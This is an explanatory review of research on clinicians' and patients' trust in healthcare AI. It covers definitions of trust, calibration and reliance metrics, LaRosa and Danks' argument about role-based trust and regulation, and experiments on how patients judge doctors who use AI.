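# Clinicians' trust in healthcare AI: the role a system is given and the competence it is believed to have

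## What does it mean for a clinician to trust a decision-support system?

A clinical decision-support system is software that gives a doctor, nurse or other clinician a diagnosis, risk score, alert or treatment suggestion for a particular patient. Older systems apply rules written by people. Many newer ones use machine learning, in which a program builds a mathematical model from past data, and their errors are harder to predict. The clinician normally remains responsible for the final decision, and so must decide whether to follow each piece of advice. Researchers in psychology, engineering and medicine mostly study this choice as a matter of trust, a word they use in several senses.

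The advice comes in different forms. An image reader marks signs of disease on a scan, a photograph or a tissue slide. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Trust in Healthcare* (Asan, Bayrak and Choudhury, 2020) mentions LYNA, which detects breast cancer in images of lymph node biopsies. An alarm runs in the background and interrupts staff when a patient's data look dangerous. The same paper gives the example of the WAVE Clinical Platform, which identifies high-risk patients from their vital signs and which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in early 2018. A treatment recommender proposes an action. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies, one of which concerns a web-based recommender for treating major depression in adults. A doctor can also consult a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained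 on text and answers questions in ordinary language. For example, she might describe a patient with an unexplained fever to ChatGPT and ask which diagnoses she may have overlooked.

How a clinician follows a system's advice depends on the form the advice takes. A radiologist follows an image reader by putting its finding in her report, and a psychiatrist follows a recommender by prescribing what it recommends. A nurse relies on an alarm when she responds to it, and just as much when she skips a round because it hasn't sounded.

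### An attitude, an act and a property

The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on organisations. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects that party to do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it. They were writing about managers and employees, who seem to act of their own will, but automation researchers have since adopted their model. Lee and See wrote about machines in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in *Human Factors*. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. The agent may be a person or a piece of automation.

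Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs about the system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. They define trust as the attitude, while the willingness in the older definition is closer to the intention. For the study of clinicians, this difference matters less than the fact that both definitions treat trust as a state of mind, distinct from using the system.

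Trust differs from reliance, which is the observable act of following advice. Mayer and colleagues point out that a person who is willing to trust takes a risk only by acting on that trust. A radiologist risks nothing by thinking well of an image-reading system, but when she signs a report because the system rated the image "normal", she exposes the patient and herself to its errors. Mayer and colleagues argue that people act when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation, so the same level of trust may be enough for a doctor to accept a suggested follow-up date but too little for her to accept a suggested amputation.

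Reliance can also occur without much trust. In an example from the 1995 article, an employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. In *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, Singh and Mayer add that people may rely on something because they have no viable alternative. In a hospital, a protocol may oblige a nurse to answer every alarm, and a junior doctor at three in the morning may have an image reader but no radiologist. People can also trust a system without using it. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automatic system but leave it off because they lack the time to engage it or the effort outweighs the benefit.

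Trustworthiness is what makes trust deserved. Mayer and colleagues divide it into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a system that finds lung nodules well may be useless on fractures. Benevolence is the trustee's wish to do good to the truster, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles the truster accepts. Singh and Mayer stress that in this model all three are the truster's perceptions. Lee and See instead use "trustworthiness" to mean the automation's actual capability. Both ideas are needed to ask whether a doctor's trust is warranted, and it is clearest to keep "trustworthiness" for the property of the system and to call the doctor's belief about it "perceived trustworthiness".

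Benevolence and integrity are hard to apply to software, because a program has no wishes in the ordinary sense. Lee and See therefore describe the grounds of trust in automation as performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and how reliably, and corresponds to ability. Process is how the system works and whether its algorithms suit the situation, and corresponds to integrity. Purpose is why the designers built the system and whether people are using it as intended, and corresponds to benevolence.

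Performance figures alone can mislead. Asan and colleagues give the example of a machine-learning model for skin cancer whose developers drew less than 5% of its training data from dark-skinned patients. A dermatologist who knows only the model's average accuracy has no reason to trust its answers less for some patients than for others. If she also knows how the developers trained it, which is information about process, she has reason to be cautious about its answers for dark-skinned patients before anyone has found an error.

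Singh and Mayer look for benevolence and integrity in the organisation together with its technology. This seems to suit clinical systems better than looking for them in the code. Suppose a hospital configures a treatment recommender to rank cheaper drugs first. A doctor who has no complaint about the software's pharmacology may still doubt whose interests the ranking serves, and her doubt is about the hospital's choice.

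According to Lee and See, trust can be quite stable when it has several grounds and volatile when it has only one. In a 2018 paper on patients' trust in doctors, Emily LaRosa and David Danks make a related distinction between behavioral trust, which rests on a trustee's predictability, and understanding trust, which rests on knowing why the trustee acts as it does. Mayer and colleagues would not consider predictability sufficient for trust. They observe that a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is perfectly predictable, but nobody trusts him with bad news.

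Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and a system's capabilities. Over-trust exceeds those capabilities, and under-trust, which they call "distrust", falls short of them. They add two refinements that matter in medicine. Resolution is how finely trust responds to differences in capability, and specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment or just to the system as a whole. The dermatologist who expects 90% accuracy for every patient may be right on average, yet she over-trusts the skin cancer model with some patients and under-trusts it with others. Calibrated trust helps a patient when it rises and falls with how well the system performs on that patient's kind of case.

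More trust is therefore not always better. Asan and colleagues argue for an "optimal" level that keeps some scepticism, rather than the highest possible level, though they concede that nobody had a quantitative measure of that optimum.

### Two ways of measuring trust

Researchers can't observe an attitude directly, so they ask people about it or infer it from what people do. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, counted thirty measures in use. Most were questionnaires or records of behaviour, and a few were physiological, such as heart rate and eye tracking.

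A typical questionnaire asks for agreement with short statements on a seven-point scale. The six items in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) include "I trust the AI" and "I can depend on the AI". The most popular published instrument is a twelve-item checklist from 2000 by Jian, Bisantz and Drury. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024) had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rate them on the checklist. The answers fitted two scales, one for trust and one for distrust, rather than the single scale its designers proposed. A single total can therefore give the same score to someone who feels little of either and someone who feels a good deal of both. Many researchers write their own questions instead of using a validated instrument, and often ask just one. Mertz and colleagues found a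 more basic problem in healthcare research, where only 15 of their 40 studies defined trust explicitly and no two of the definitions were the same.

The common behavioural measures of trust are the share of cases in which a person's answer agrees with the system's and the share in which she changes her first answer after seeing the advice. Researchers also record whether she verifies the output, how long she takes to decide and whether she hands the task over. Some measure agreement separately for each type of advice. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, a study from outside medicine, reports the percentage of bags participants rejected when the aid indicated a target and, separately, the percentage they passed when it indicated none. That split would suit a hospital alarm well, because it separates how a nurse responds when the alarm sounds from what she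 does when it is silent.

Self-reported trust sometimes matches behaviour, but not always. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites work by Yu and colleagues in which the two were closely related, and work by Wiegmann and colleagues in which people's estimates of an aid's reliability did not match their use of it. It also cites Schmitt and colleagues, who gave participants a conversational bot to help with multiple-choice comprehension questions and found such a large difference between stated trust and behaviour that they named it the "trust reliance paradox". Doctors' ratings can also differ from their behaviour.

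If trust is an attitude and reliance is an act with several causes, we should expect the two to diverge sometimes. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), on explainable AI, therefore recommends measuring trust with scales and reliance by observing behaviour, since a researcher who substitutes one measure for the other risks confusing the two. Self-confidence is probably the most important of the other causes of reliance. Kohn and colleagues describe a pair of questions, one about trust in the automation and one about confidence in doing the task alone. The theory is that people rely on the system when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. By that logic, a senior radiologist who rates an image reader highly but rates herself higher will overrule it when they disagree, while an intern who thinks less of the software than she does will follow it if he thinks even less of his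 own ability.

A questionnaire at the end of a session produces a single rating of the whole system, whereas clinicians may rely on it in some cases and not others. Agreement with the system doesn't necessarily show reliance, because a doctor may have reached the same diagnosis without it. Neither a rating nor an agreement rate accounts for whether the advice was correct.

### Two hundred diagnoses

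*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that take into account whether the advice was correct. Over-reliance usually means following wrong advice, and under-reliance rejecting correct advice. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that people follow, and the under-reliance rate is the share of correct advice that they reject.

In an invented example, a system answers 200 yes/no diagnostic questions and gets 170 right. Three clinicians each see all 200 answers. Because each question has only two possible answers, a clinician who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one.

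| Clinician | Wrong answers followed, of 30 | Over-reliance | Right answers rejected, of 170 | Under-reliance | Correct diagnoses, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, who always follows | 30 | 100% | 0 | 0% | 170 (85%) |
| B, who overrides often | 10 | 33.3% | 34 | 20% | 156 (78%) |
| C, who overrides seldom | 15 | 50% | 10 | 5.9% | 175 (87.5%) |

Clinician B has the lowest rate of over-reliance, so an audit that counted only how often clinicians followed wrong advice would rank her first, yet she has the worst score. She catches 20 of the system's errors, more than anyone else, but also rejects 34 of its correct answers, so she gets 14 fewer diagnoses right than the system does alone. Clinician C accepts half of the system's errors but still gets five more diagnoses right than it does.

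The system's right answers outnumber its wrong ones by 170 to 30, or about 5.7 to 1, so overriding it improves accuracy only if a clinician is more than 5.7 times as likely to reject a given wrong answer as a given right one. B rejects 67% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, a ratio of 3.3. C rejects 50% and 5.9%, a ratio of 8.5. B can tell wrong answers from right ones to some extent, but not well enough for a system this good. If the system had been right in only 140 of the 200 cases, the threshold would have fallen to 2.3, and B, rejecting the same percentages of wrong and right answers, would have been correct in 76% of cases against the system's 70%. Whether her scepticism helps or harms her patients depends on how competent the system is, which is why a clinician's belief about that competence matters so much.

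Following a wrong answer does not by itself show over-trust. Suppose A correctly expects the system to be right 85% of the time and knows that she cannot tell which answers are wrong. Her best policy is then to follow every answer, so she will over-rely in all 30 cases where the system is wrong, even though she has not overestimated its overall accuracy. Raees and Papangelis would still not call her reliance appropriate, because they reserve the term for people who distinguish correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. That is a fair use of the term, but it does not mean that A should imitate B. A general warning to trust the system less would not help her tell wrong answers from right ones.

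A's row in the table also does not establish automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking. A clinician who examined every image carefully and found nothing to object to would have the same figures as one who clicked "accept" without looking, but only the second would show the bias.

The rates also don't account for what the clinician would have decided alone. Suppose C had written down her own diagnosis before seeing each answer, and had already made the same mistake in 11 of the 15 errors she followed. The advice would then have led her astray four times at most. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, which Raees and Papangelis found in about half of the studies. It counts only cases where the person and the system initially disagree, and measures how often the person switches to correct advice or rejects incorrect advice. This requires a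 two-step procedure in which people give their own answer before seeing the advice. Twenty of the 22 studies used such a procedure, and 20 of the 22 tested lay people or crowd workers, so the studies are more useful for their methods than as evidence about doctors.

Overall accuracy also counts every error equally, which no clinician would. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients who are flagged, and specificity is the share of healthy patients who are cleared. Suppose 40 of the 200 patients have the disease, and the system flags 30 of them (a sensitivity of 75%) and clears 140 of the 160 healthy patients (a specificity of 87.5%). Its 30 errors are 10 missed cases and 20 false alarms. C might correct 15 false alarms and no missed cases, while another clinician might correct all 10 missed cases and five false alarms. If each also rejects 10 correct all-clears, both have an overall accuracy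 of 87.5% and the same over-reliance and under-reliance, but C has found 30 of the 40 patients with the disease and the other clinician has found all 40.

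## What did LaRosa and Danks argue about AI and trust in medicine?

In *Impacts on Trust of Healthcare AI* (2018), LaRosa and Danks write about trust between people, and above all about a patient's trust in a doctor who uses AI. Research on trust in medical AI usually concerns doctors' or patients' trust in the machine. The paper, written when both were at Carnegie Mellon University, is a philosophical argument and contains no data. Its account of where trust comes from is general enough to extend to a doctor's trust in a decision-support system, but LaRosa and Danks do not extend it that way themselves.

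One of their examples is a robot that looks after an elderly parent at home. If the robot does the chores, the parent's children may have more time for conversation when they visit, or they may visit less because the parent no longer needs their help. A safety test would not detect this effect, because the robot could be safe in either case. LaRosa and Danks think AI can change the relationship between patient and doctor in a similarly indirect way, for better or worse.

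### Two kinds of trust

They describe trust much as Mayer and colleagues do, and then ask what the truster's expectations rest on.

Unlike behavioral trust, understanding trust carries over to new situations. A driver has behavioral trust in her car when she expects it to start in the morning because it has started on other mornings, even if she knows nothing about engines. All her evidence comes from familiar conditions, so she can't use it to predict what the car will do in truly novel ones. Someone who has understanding trust in a close friend knows the friend's beliefs, desires, values and intentions, and can use that knowledge to work out how the friend would probably act in a situation neither of them has faced before.

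A person can have both kinds of trust in the same trustee, or only one. Someone may understand an old friend well but be unable to predict whether the friend will arrive on time, or may know to the minute when a neighbour leaves for work without knowing why.

Danks (2017), in *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies*, had already explained to a general audience why the distinction matters for AI. His main example was the self-driving car. Predictability is a good basis for trusting a machine that does the same thing every time, but people want autonomous systems partly because these systems can find good actions that nobody expected. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, won a game against the champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that Danks says no human player would have made. The more often a system finds such unexpected actions, the harder it is to trust it on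 predictability alone.

People surprise each other too, but they cope because they reason in roughly similar ways and can usually infer one another's motives. The same inference can fail badly with a machine. When a ball rolls into the road, most drivers slow down in case a child runs after it. A self-driving car may detect only an obstacle and swerve round it without slowing. A passenger who assumed the car shared her concern about children would have misjudged it, and she might not discover her mistake by watching it drive for longer.

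Autonomous weapons present the same difficulty, with more at stake. A weapon flexible enough to count as autonomous will not behave very predictably in the changing conditions of war. Soldiers would therefore need to understand its values, beliefs and dispositions, but the way armed forces now acquire, train with and deploy such weapons gives soldiers no chance to learn these.

LaRosa and Danks think behavioral trust is generally the kind suited to artefacts. They allow that someone could have understanding trust in an artefact, but think it is far more common between people. Their argument about patients does not depend on whether software can earn understanding trust, because it concerns patients' trust in their doctors.

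### Trust that comes with a role

People often trust strangers because of the positions they hold. A customer trusts the mechanic at his local garage, for example, because he assumes the garage would not employ her if she lacked the skills. LaRosa and Danks call this role-based trust. They describe it as a way of arriving at either behavioral trust or understanding trust, depending on what defines the role, rather than as a third kind of trust.

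A garbage collector's role is largely defined by behaviour, such as picking up the rubbish every Wednesday morning. Residents who know only the role can expect that behaviour, so they have behavioral trust in the collector even if they know nothing about his values and beliefs. Knowledge and skill largely define the role of a doctor. A patient who meets a doctor for the first time can assume that she knows human physiology, puts his health above her own preferences and intends to improve it. Because he already has beliefs about why she will act as she does, he starts with understanding trust, which later experience can strengthen or weaken.

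The patient could hardly have behavioral trust in his doctor. Patients often can't predict which test or drug a doctor will order, because the doctor knows things they don't.

LaRosa and Danks move rather quickly from a skilled role to understanding trust, which they define by beliefs about why the trustee acts as it does in a particular case. A new patient knows roughly what doctors in general know and want, but not why this doctor chose one blood-pressure drug over another. Her role seems to give him something more like a reasonable presumption about her aims and competence. But that presumption does carry over to new situations, as the rest of their argument requires.

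What a role requires can also change. Under the older, paternalistic model, a patient expected his doctor to put his health ahead of his other wishes and to decide for him. From the late 1980s, partly because of the AIDS epidemic, patients in the West increasingly became partners in their own care. A doctor can no longer assume she knows what her patient values, so she has to ask, and he will probably trust her less if she doesn't find out. Patients make this harder by assuming that their doctors share their values. In one of the paper's examples, a patient who takes lithium for bipolar disorder needs weekly blood tests to keep the drug from building up to harmful levels. He finds the tests a burden, and when the doctor rightly insists on them, he concludes that she has the wrong priorities.

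Hospital patients must also trust a whole team, and they meet many of its members only briefly. LaRosa and Danks think that role-based trust matters even more in this setting, and that a failure by one member can damage trust in the whole team.

### Licence, social role and experience

Patients come to have understanding trust in a doctor by three routes, and AI can support or damage each.

A doctor's licence shows the patient that an official body has checked her skills, knowledge and basic values. It can justify his trust only if the body's standards are public, so that others can examine and criticise them. When a system takes over one of the doctor's tasks, her licence is no longer evidence of how well that task is done. The patient then needs to know whether anyone has approved the system for that task, and the effect on his trust will depend on whether regulators have a suitable way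 to approve it.

A doctor's social role is what people take a doctor to be, which may differ from what her licence certifies. Patients credit her with the knowledge and values that the role requires. If they come to see doctors as "mere users" of AI, they will stop thinking of them as having distinctive knowledge and lose a reason to trust them. But if they see doctors using the same software as intelligent users, who understand it and can judge its output, they may credit them with even more expertise than before.

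Through repeated consultations, a patient learns how able his doctor is and whether she listens. LaRosa and Danks expect a diagnostic system to improve this experience, and so increase his trust in her, if it prevents wrong diagnoses, missed diagnoses and bad prescriptions. They expect it to worsen his experience and reduce his trust if it performs poorly, for instance by raising many false alarms, and the doctor lets it make her decisions.

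These effects can oppose each other. A patient may get better diagnoses from a doctor who uses a system but think less of her as an authority because she seems to delegate so much. The theory doesn't determine which effect is larger, and LaRosa and Danks say that the net benefit or harm is "an empirical matter".

### A system that selects what the doctor sees

Their most detailed example is an AI that monitors a patient and presents "appropriate" information to his doctor. Suppose a man with heart failure answers a program's questions at home every day about his weight, sleep and pills. Before each appointment, the program picks five items out of several hundred and shows them to his cardiologist.

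The patient's experience of care may also improve. LaRosa and Danks cite Lucas and colleagues (2014), who found that people are often more willing to disclose information to a computer than to a person, particularly when it reflects badly on them. He might tell the program, but not his cardiologist, that he has stopped taking a drug. With better information, she can choose a better treatment and perhaps spare him some expensive tests.

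The program may also change how the patient sees his doctor's role. People expect doctors to talk to their patients, which is one reason a patient can assume that his doctor knows what he has been going through. If a program asks the questions, he can no longer assume this just because she is his doctor. He may feel that she has off-loaded important work, even if she now knows more about him than before.

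The problem with the licence is the word "appropriate", because someone has to decide that a missed pill matters and a bad night's sleep does not. In this example, the program decides. A regulator can measure how fast the program responds or how accurately it records a weight, but such simple measures of behaviour cannot show that it picks the right five items. If regulators approve it on those measures alone, whoever licenses the cardiologist must make sure she can judge the selection herself, perhaps by requiring her to understand how the program works. LaRosa and Danks do not much mind whether the doctor or the software is checked, as long as somebody evaluates the judgement wherever it is made.

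### Devices and interventions

LaRosa and Danks think it more practical to regulate such a program as a new medical intervention than as a device, and they prefer that approach. The argument comes from a 2017 article by Danks and Alex John London, *Regulating Autonomous Systems*, and depends on how one specifies a system's purpose.

Some functions consist of performing a behaviour. A surgical robot's job might be to stitch any incision its camera can see, while the surgeon decides when to use it. A regulator can write performance standards for stitching and test the robot against them, as with any other device. Other functions consist of achieving an outcome or serving a value, such as finding the treatment that best balances a patient's interests. A system with that job has to judge for itself what each situation calls for. A regulator cannot foresee every situation the system will meet,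 and so cannot write a complete set of standards.

Drug regulators have long dealt with this kind of ignorance by letting a new drug into use in stages and learning as they go how well it works and for which patients. LaRosa and Danks want regulators to treat the more autonomous systems similarly, and they point out that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has such a process.

Staged trials would show how a system behaves in a wider range of situations. They would not show why it behaves that way, so they would not give anyone trust based on understanding the software. A doctor who has the results can tell her patient where the system performs well and where it has not been tested. This supports the patient's trust in her, which is the trust LaRosa and Danks care about.

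### Three proposed rules

The paper ends with three rules for regulators.

LaRosa and Danks argue that doctors who use AI systems must have training that an independent outside group oversees, measures and approves, so that patients don't see them as "mere button-pushers". Regulators could use existing continuing education, or regulators and insurers could require certain knowledge before a doctor uses a system. LaRosa and Danks would have licensing bodies oversee the training and name the American Medical Association, although state medical boards license doctors in the United States. Whether or not the training makes doctors better at using AI, it can protect their social role only if patients know about it.

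LaRosa and Danks argue that doctors must not use AI in a patient's care without the "educated consent" of the patient or caregiver. Informed consent requires only that the patient receive the relevant information, but educated consent requires a conversation about what the system can and cannot do, and might include a chance to try it first. The purpose is again to protect trust in the doctor, because a patient who finds out later that a machine was involved may feel betrayed. They admit that educated consent would be a substantial burden, since the systems are hard to understand. They suggest that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the federal health insurance programmes, could make patient education a condition of payment, and that private insurers would probably do the same.

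Until an AI is the accepted "standard of care", the doctor must offer the alternative of a human doing the same task. A patient with no alternative can only accept the AI on blind faith, which LaRosa and Danks regard as a return to paternalism. The rule also supports their case for treating AI systems as interventions, because "standard of care" covers how and where doctors use a technology as well as the technology itself. But the human alternative exists only while enough people still practise the task, and a hospital that adopts a successful system may gradually lose them.

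### When the doctor seems to hand over the judgement

Researchers can test the argument about social role. If it is right, patients should trust a doctor less when she seems to leave the judgement to a system, and at least as much when she seems to use the system skilfully.

Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, came close to testing this in two online experiments in Germany. Participants read four short stories about visits to an eye doctor and imagined being the patient. The doctor was always a stranger to them. The first experiment had 489 participants in three groups. One group read about a doctor who used no AI. In the second group's stories, the AI highlighted features in images of the retina (descriptive support) and the doctor made the diagnosis. In the third group's stories, the AI also suggested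 a preliminary diagnosis for the doctor to review (diagnostic support).

On a seven-point scale, mean trust in the doctor's decisions was 5.28 without AI, 5.37 with descriptive support and 5.00 with diagnostic support. Only the drop for diagnostic support was statistically significant. Ratings of the doctor's trustworthiness followed the same pattern, and participants who read about diagnostic support were more likely to think she would overlook their individual circumstances. Many wrote that they feared doctors would rely too much on the AI. To prevent this, some suggested that the doctor commit to a diagnosis before looking at the AI's.

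The second experiment tested this with 570 people. In some versions the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, and in others she made her own assessment first.

| How the doctor used AI | Trust in the decisions | Trustworthiness of the doctor | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 5.28 | 5.54 |
| Highlighted features, seen together with the images | 5.51 | 5.51 | 5.89 |
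| Highlighted features, seen after her own assessment | 5.54 | 5.51 | 5.84 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen together with the images | 4.87 | 4.86 | 5.38 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen after her own assessment | 5.35 | 5.36 | 5.67 |

A suggested diagnosis reduced trust only when the doctor saw it before she had made up her own mind. When she assessed the images first, trust was about half a point higher and did not differ significantly from trust in a doctor without AI. The two versions used the same software and differed only in whether the doctor visibly exercised her own judgement, so the result is much as LaRosa and Danks would expect. Trust was also significantly higher with descriptive support than without AI, which fits their idea that patients may think more highly of an intelligent user of AI, though the first experiment found no such gain.

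The results also suggest that patients' trust is a poor guide to where judgement takes place. A system that highlights features in an image selects what the doctor attends to, as the monitoring program does in the heart failure example. LaRosa and Danks thought such selection needed as much scrutiny as any other medical judgement, but participants seem to have regarded it as harmless help.

The differences were modest, and every average was above the scale's midpoint. Willingness to follow the doctor's advice did not vary significantly in the first experiment and varied less than trust in the second. Schaffernak and colleagues point out that all four stories ended with a worrying result, and that people may follow advice as a precaution even when they doubt how the doctor reached it. The participants were about 25 on average, much younger than most glaucoma patients, and around 70% were women.

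A study by Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, is harder to reconcile with the theory. They showed 1,276 US adults invented advertisements for family doctors. Each advertisement either did not mention AI or stated that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. On a five-point scale, trustworthiness averaged 3.88 with no mention of AI, 3.66 for administrative use, 3.62 for diagnosis and 3.61 for treatment. Participants also considered the doctors who used AI less competent and less empathic, and were less willing to make an appointment with them.

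Reis and colleagues found that a doctor who advertised using AI for paperwork lost nearly as much trust as one who advertised using it to help with diagnosis, and no rating differed significantly between the three uses. If people lose trust because a doctor hands over her medical judgement, using AI for paperwork should not have reduced it. Perhaps the mere mention of AI puts some people off, whatever the doctor does with it. But a reader who learns only that a doctor uses AI cannot tell whether she uses it intelligently, and some people may find it odd that she advertises it. The effects were fairly small, and the people rating the doctor were not her patients.

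In an experiment by Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), a technician seemed more expert when AI was more involved in his work. The 166 participants watched a simulated ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg. The technician either checked doubtful images against a reference book, asked an AI to check them, or worked under an AI that monitored the whole scan without being asked. Viewers rated his expertise at 5.71 under automatic monitoring, 4.99 when he asked the AI for help and 4.61 when he used the book. The theory might have suggested the opposite, since a technician who is constantly monitored by a machine seems to need less expertise of his own.

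This may be because a technician's role is closer to the garbage collector's than to the doctor's. His job was to produce a usable image for a specialist to interpret later. When a role consists mainly of following a procedure correctly, automatic checking may increase people's confidence in the work without taking away anything they valued. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they did compare their results with data from 157 people who had judged an academic adviser under the same three arrangements. The arrangement made no clear difference to the adviser's perceived expertise, so the effect of AI on a professional's standing seems to vary with the profession. The AI in the ultrasound study was also always right, which must have made anyone who worked with it look better.

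### A sick baby and a stiff joint

In *The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust*, Zondag, Rozestraten and colleagues (2024) varied what was at stake for the patient. They invited all 860 members of a patient panel at the University Medical Center Utrecht in the Netherlands, and 398 took part in April 2019. All were current or former hospital patients, unlike most participants in such experiments.

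Each participant read one of two stories. In the high-risk story, they were the parent of a baby in intensive care who might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the low-risk story, they had rheumatoid arthritis, and the question was whether to change their medication. The doctor recommended a treatment either alone or with the help of a decision-support system. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate her competence, integrity and benevolence, the three parts of trustworthiness in Mayer and colleagues' model.

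In the arthritis story, the median rating was 6.0 on all three scales with or without the system. In the sepsis story, the median for competence was 5.8 without the system and 5.6 with it, and the median for integrity was 6.3 without it and 6.0 with it. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the one for integrity came close (P = .06). Zondag and colleagues' main comparison therefore did not show that a decision-support system lowers trust in the doctor.

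Zondag and colleagues did find a difference among women who read the sepsis story. Women gave the doctor a median of 6.0 for competence when she worked alone and 5.4 when she used the system, and their ratings of her integrity fell from 6.5 to 5.8. Men showed no significant change. This finding needs some caution because it rests on 94 women, and sex was one of five characteristics they examined in each story, so one or two significant results could have turned up by chance. Schaffernak and colleagues also found no sign that the effect of AI depended on the medical situation, although their four stories ranged from routine screening to an emergency. The Dutch stories differed in more than risk, since one involved a baby and a parent's fear and the other an adult with a chronic illness.

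In the arthritis story, people who trusted technology more in general gave higher ratings for integrity and benevolence, especially when the doctor used the system. LaRosa and Danks had made a related prediction that people would carry over beliefs about AI from one domain to another.

### Who gets the credit for a good diagnosis?

The argument from experience implies that if a system improves a doctor's diagnoses, her patients should trust her more. This assumes that they credit her with the improvement.

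Nurek and Kostopoulou (2023), in *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids*, review some evidence against this assumption. In experiments by Pezzo and Pezzo, students judged a doctor in a story who had followed a computer's advice. When she missed the diagnosis and the patient came to harm, they considered her less negligent than a doctor in a story with no computer. When she got the diagnosis right, they rated her decision lower than the other doctor's. The students seem to have given the computer a share of both the blame and the credit. If real patients think the same way, a doctor with an excellent system may gain less trust from her successes than LaRosa and Danks suppose, and lose less from her failures.

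A clinician may still be blamed for mistakes that are plainly her own. In the ultrasound experiment, half of the viewers saw the technician make two errors, which he corrected with the help of the AI or the book. The scan always succeeded. Across that experiment and the one on academic advising, errors lowered every rating of the professional, but Kim and colleagues found no significant effect on trust in the AI that had caught them.

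In their own experiment, Nurek and Kostopoulou asked 730 UK adults to imagine seeing a doctor about stomach pain and constipation. A computer program approved by the National Health Service recommended a test to rule out a serious disease, and the doctor either followed the recommendation or did not. The study measured satisfaction rather than trust. Before participants learned what the disease was, their satisfaction was about 20 points higher on a 100-point scale if the doctor had followed a recommendation for a non-invasive test than if the doctor had not. The gap widened when the disease turned out to be serious.

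These people did not want a doctor who showed her independence by overruling the computer. This is compatible with the German results, despite the apparent conflict, because patients may want the doctor to think for herself before she sees the advice and still want her to act on it when it recommends a precaution. A doctor looks careless if she declines to check for a serious disease after a program recommends it, whatever one thinks of the program.

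### Patients with a doctor of their own

In most of these experiments, participants judged a stranger from a few paragraphs, so the results are more informative about licence and social role than about experience. Interviews with patients provide some of the missing evidence about experience, but they cannot measure how much difference AI makes.

Berger, Håland and Solbjør (2025), in *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, interviewed 18 Norwegian men aged 59 to 79. Doctors had diagnosed the men's prostate cancer with the help of an AI that analyses MRI scans. The men trusted the health service and its staff because their earlier treatment had gone well. One talked about his hernia operation, new knee joint and shoulder. They accepted the AI largely because people they already trusted explained it and vouched for it.

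LaRosa and Danks are mainly concerned with how AI affects trust in the doctor. For these men the effect was mostly the reverse, with trust in the doctor determining how they received the AI. LaRosa and Danks allow for this, saying that a patient's healthy relationship with an AI depends on the professional he primarily trusts. However, the men were a favourable sample, because they had all agreed to the use of AI beforehand and had low-risk cancer.

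Similarly, focus group participants in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* generally said that their opinion of their doctor would not change if she used AI, and some would think better of her for keeping up with new technology. Those who had known their doctor for a long time gave this as a reason their opinion would not change. In *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Care*, by contrast, patients worried that a growing role for AI in diagnosis could make it unclear whom to trust and how competent the doctor was. People do not always know what would influence them, and someone who says AI would make no difference might still have rated the doctor in the advertisement lower. But a long relationship may well protect a doctor from the loss of trust seen in experiments, where participants judge doctors they do not know.

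In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 prostate cancer patients in Liège, Belgium, and held interviews and focus groups with 16 patients and 11 doctors. The survey described an AI that uses blood tests, medical history and MRI scans to help decide whether a man needs a biopsy. Most patients agreed that AI could improve diagnosis, but only 45% were willing to have it used in their own care, while 45% were unsure and 10% were unwilling. Among the 28 who were unsure or unwilling, more were highly concerned about losing human contact (52%) than about any other issue listed, and 48% were highly concerned about errors and who would be responsible for them.

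Their concerns lend some support to the rule that doctors must offer a human alternative, since a choice between AI and nothing is of little use to a patient who is unsure about AI. But most of the interviewed patients in both countries described a doctor who uses the system and remains responsible for the result, which is a weaker demand than the right to have a human do the whole task. The Norwegian men wanted human oversight and were more forgiving of a doctor's mistake than of a machine's. One Belgian patient insisted that there "has to be a physician behind it".

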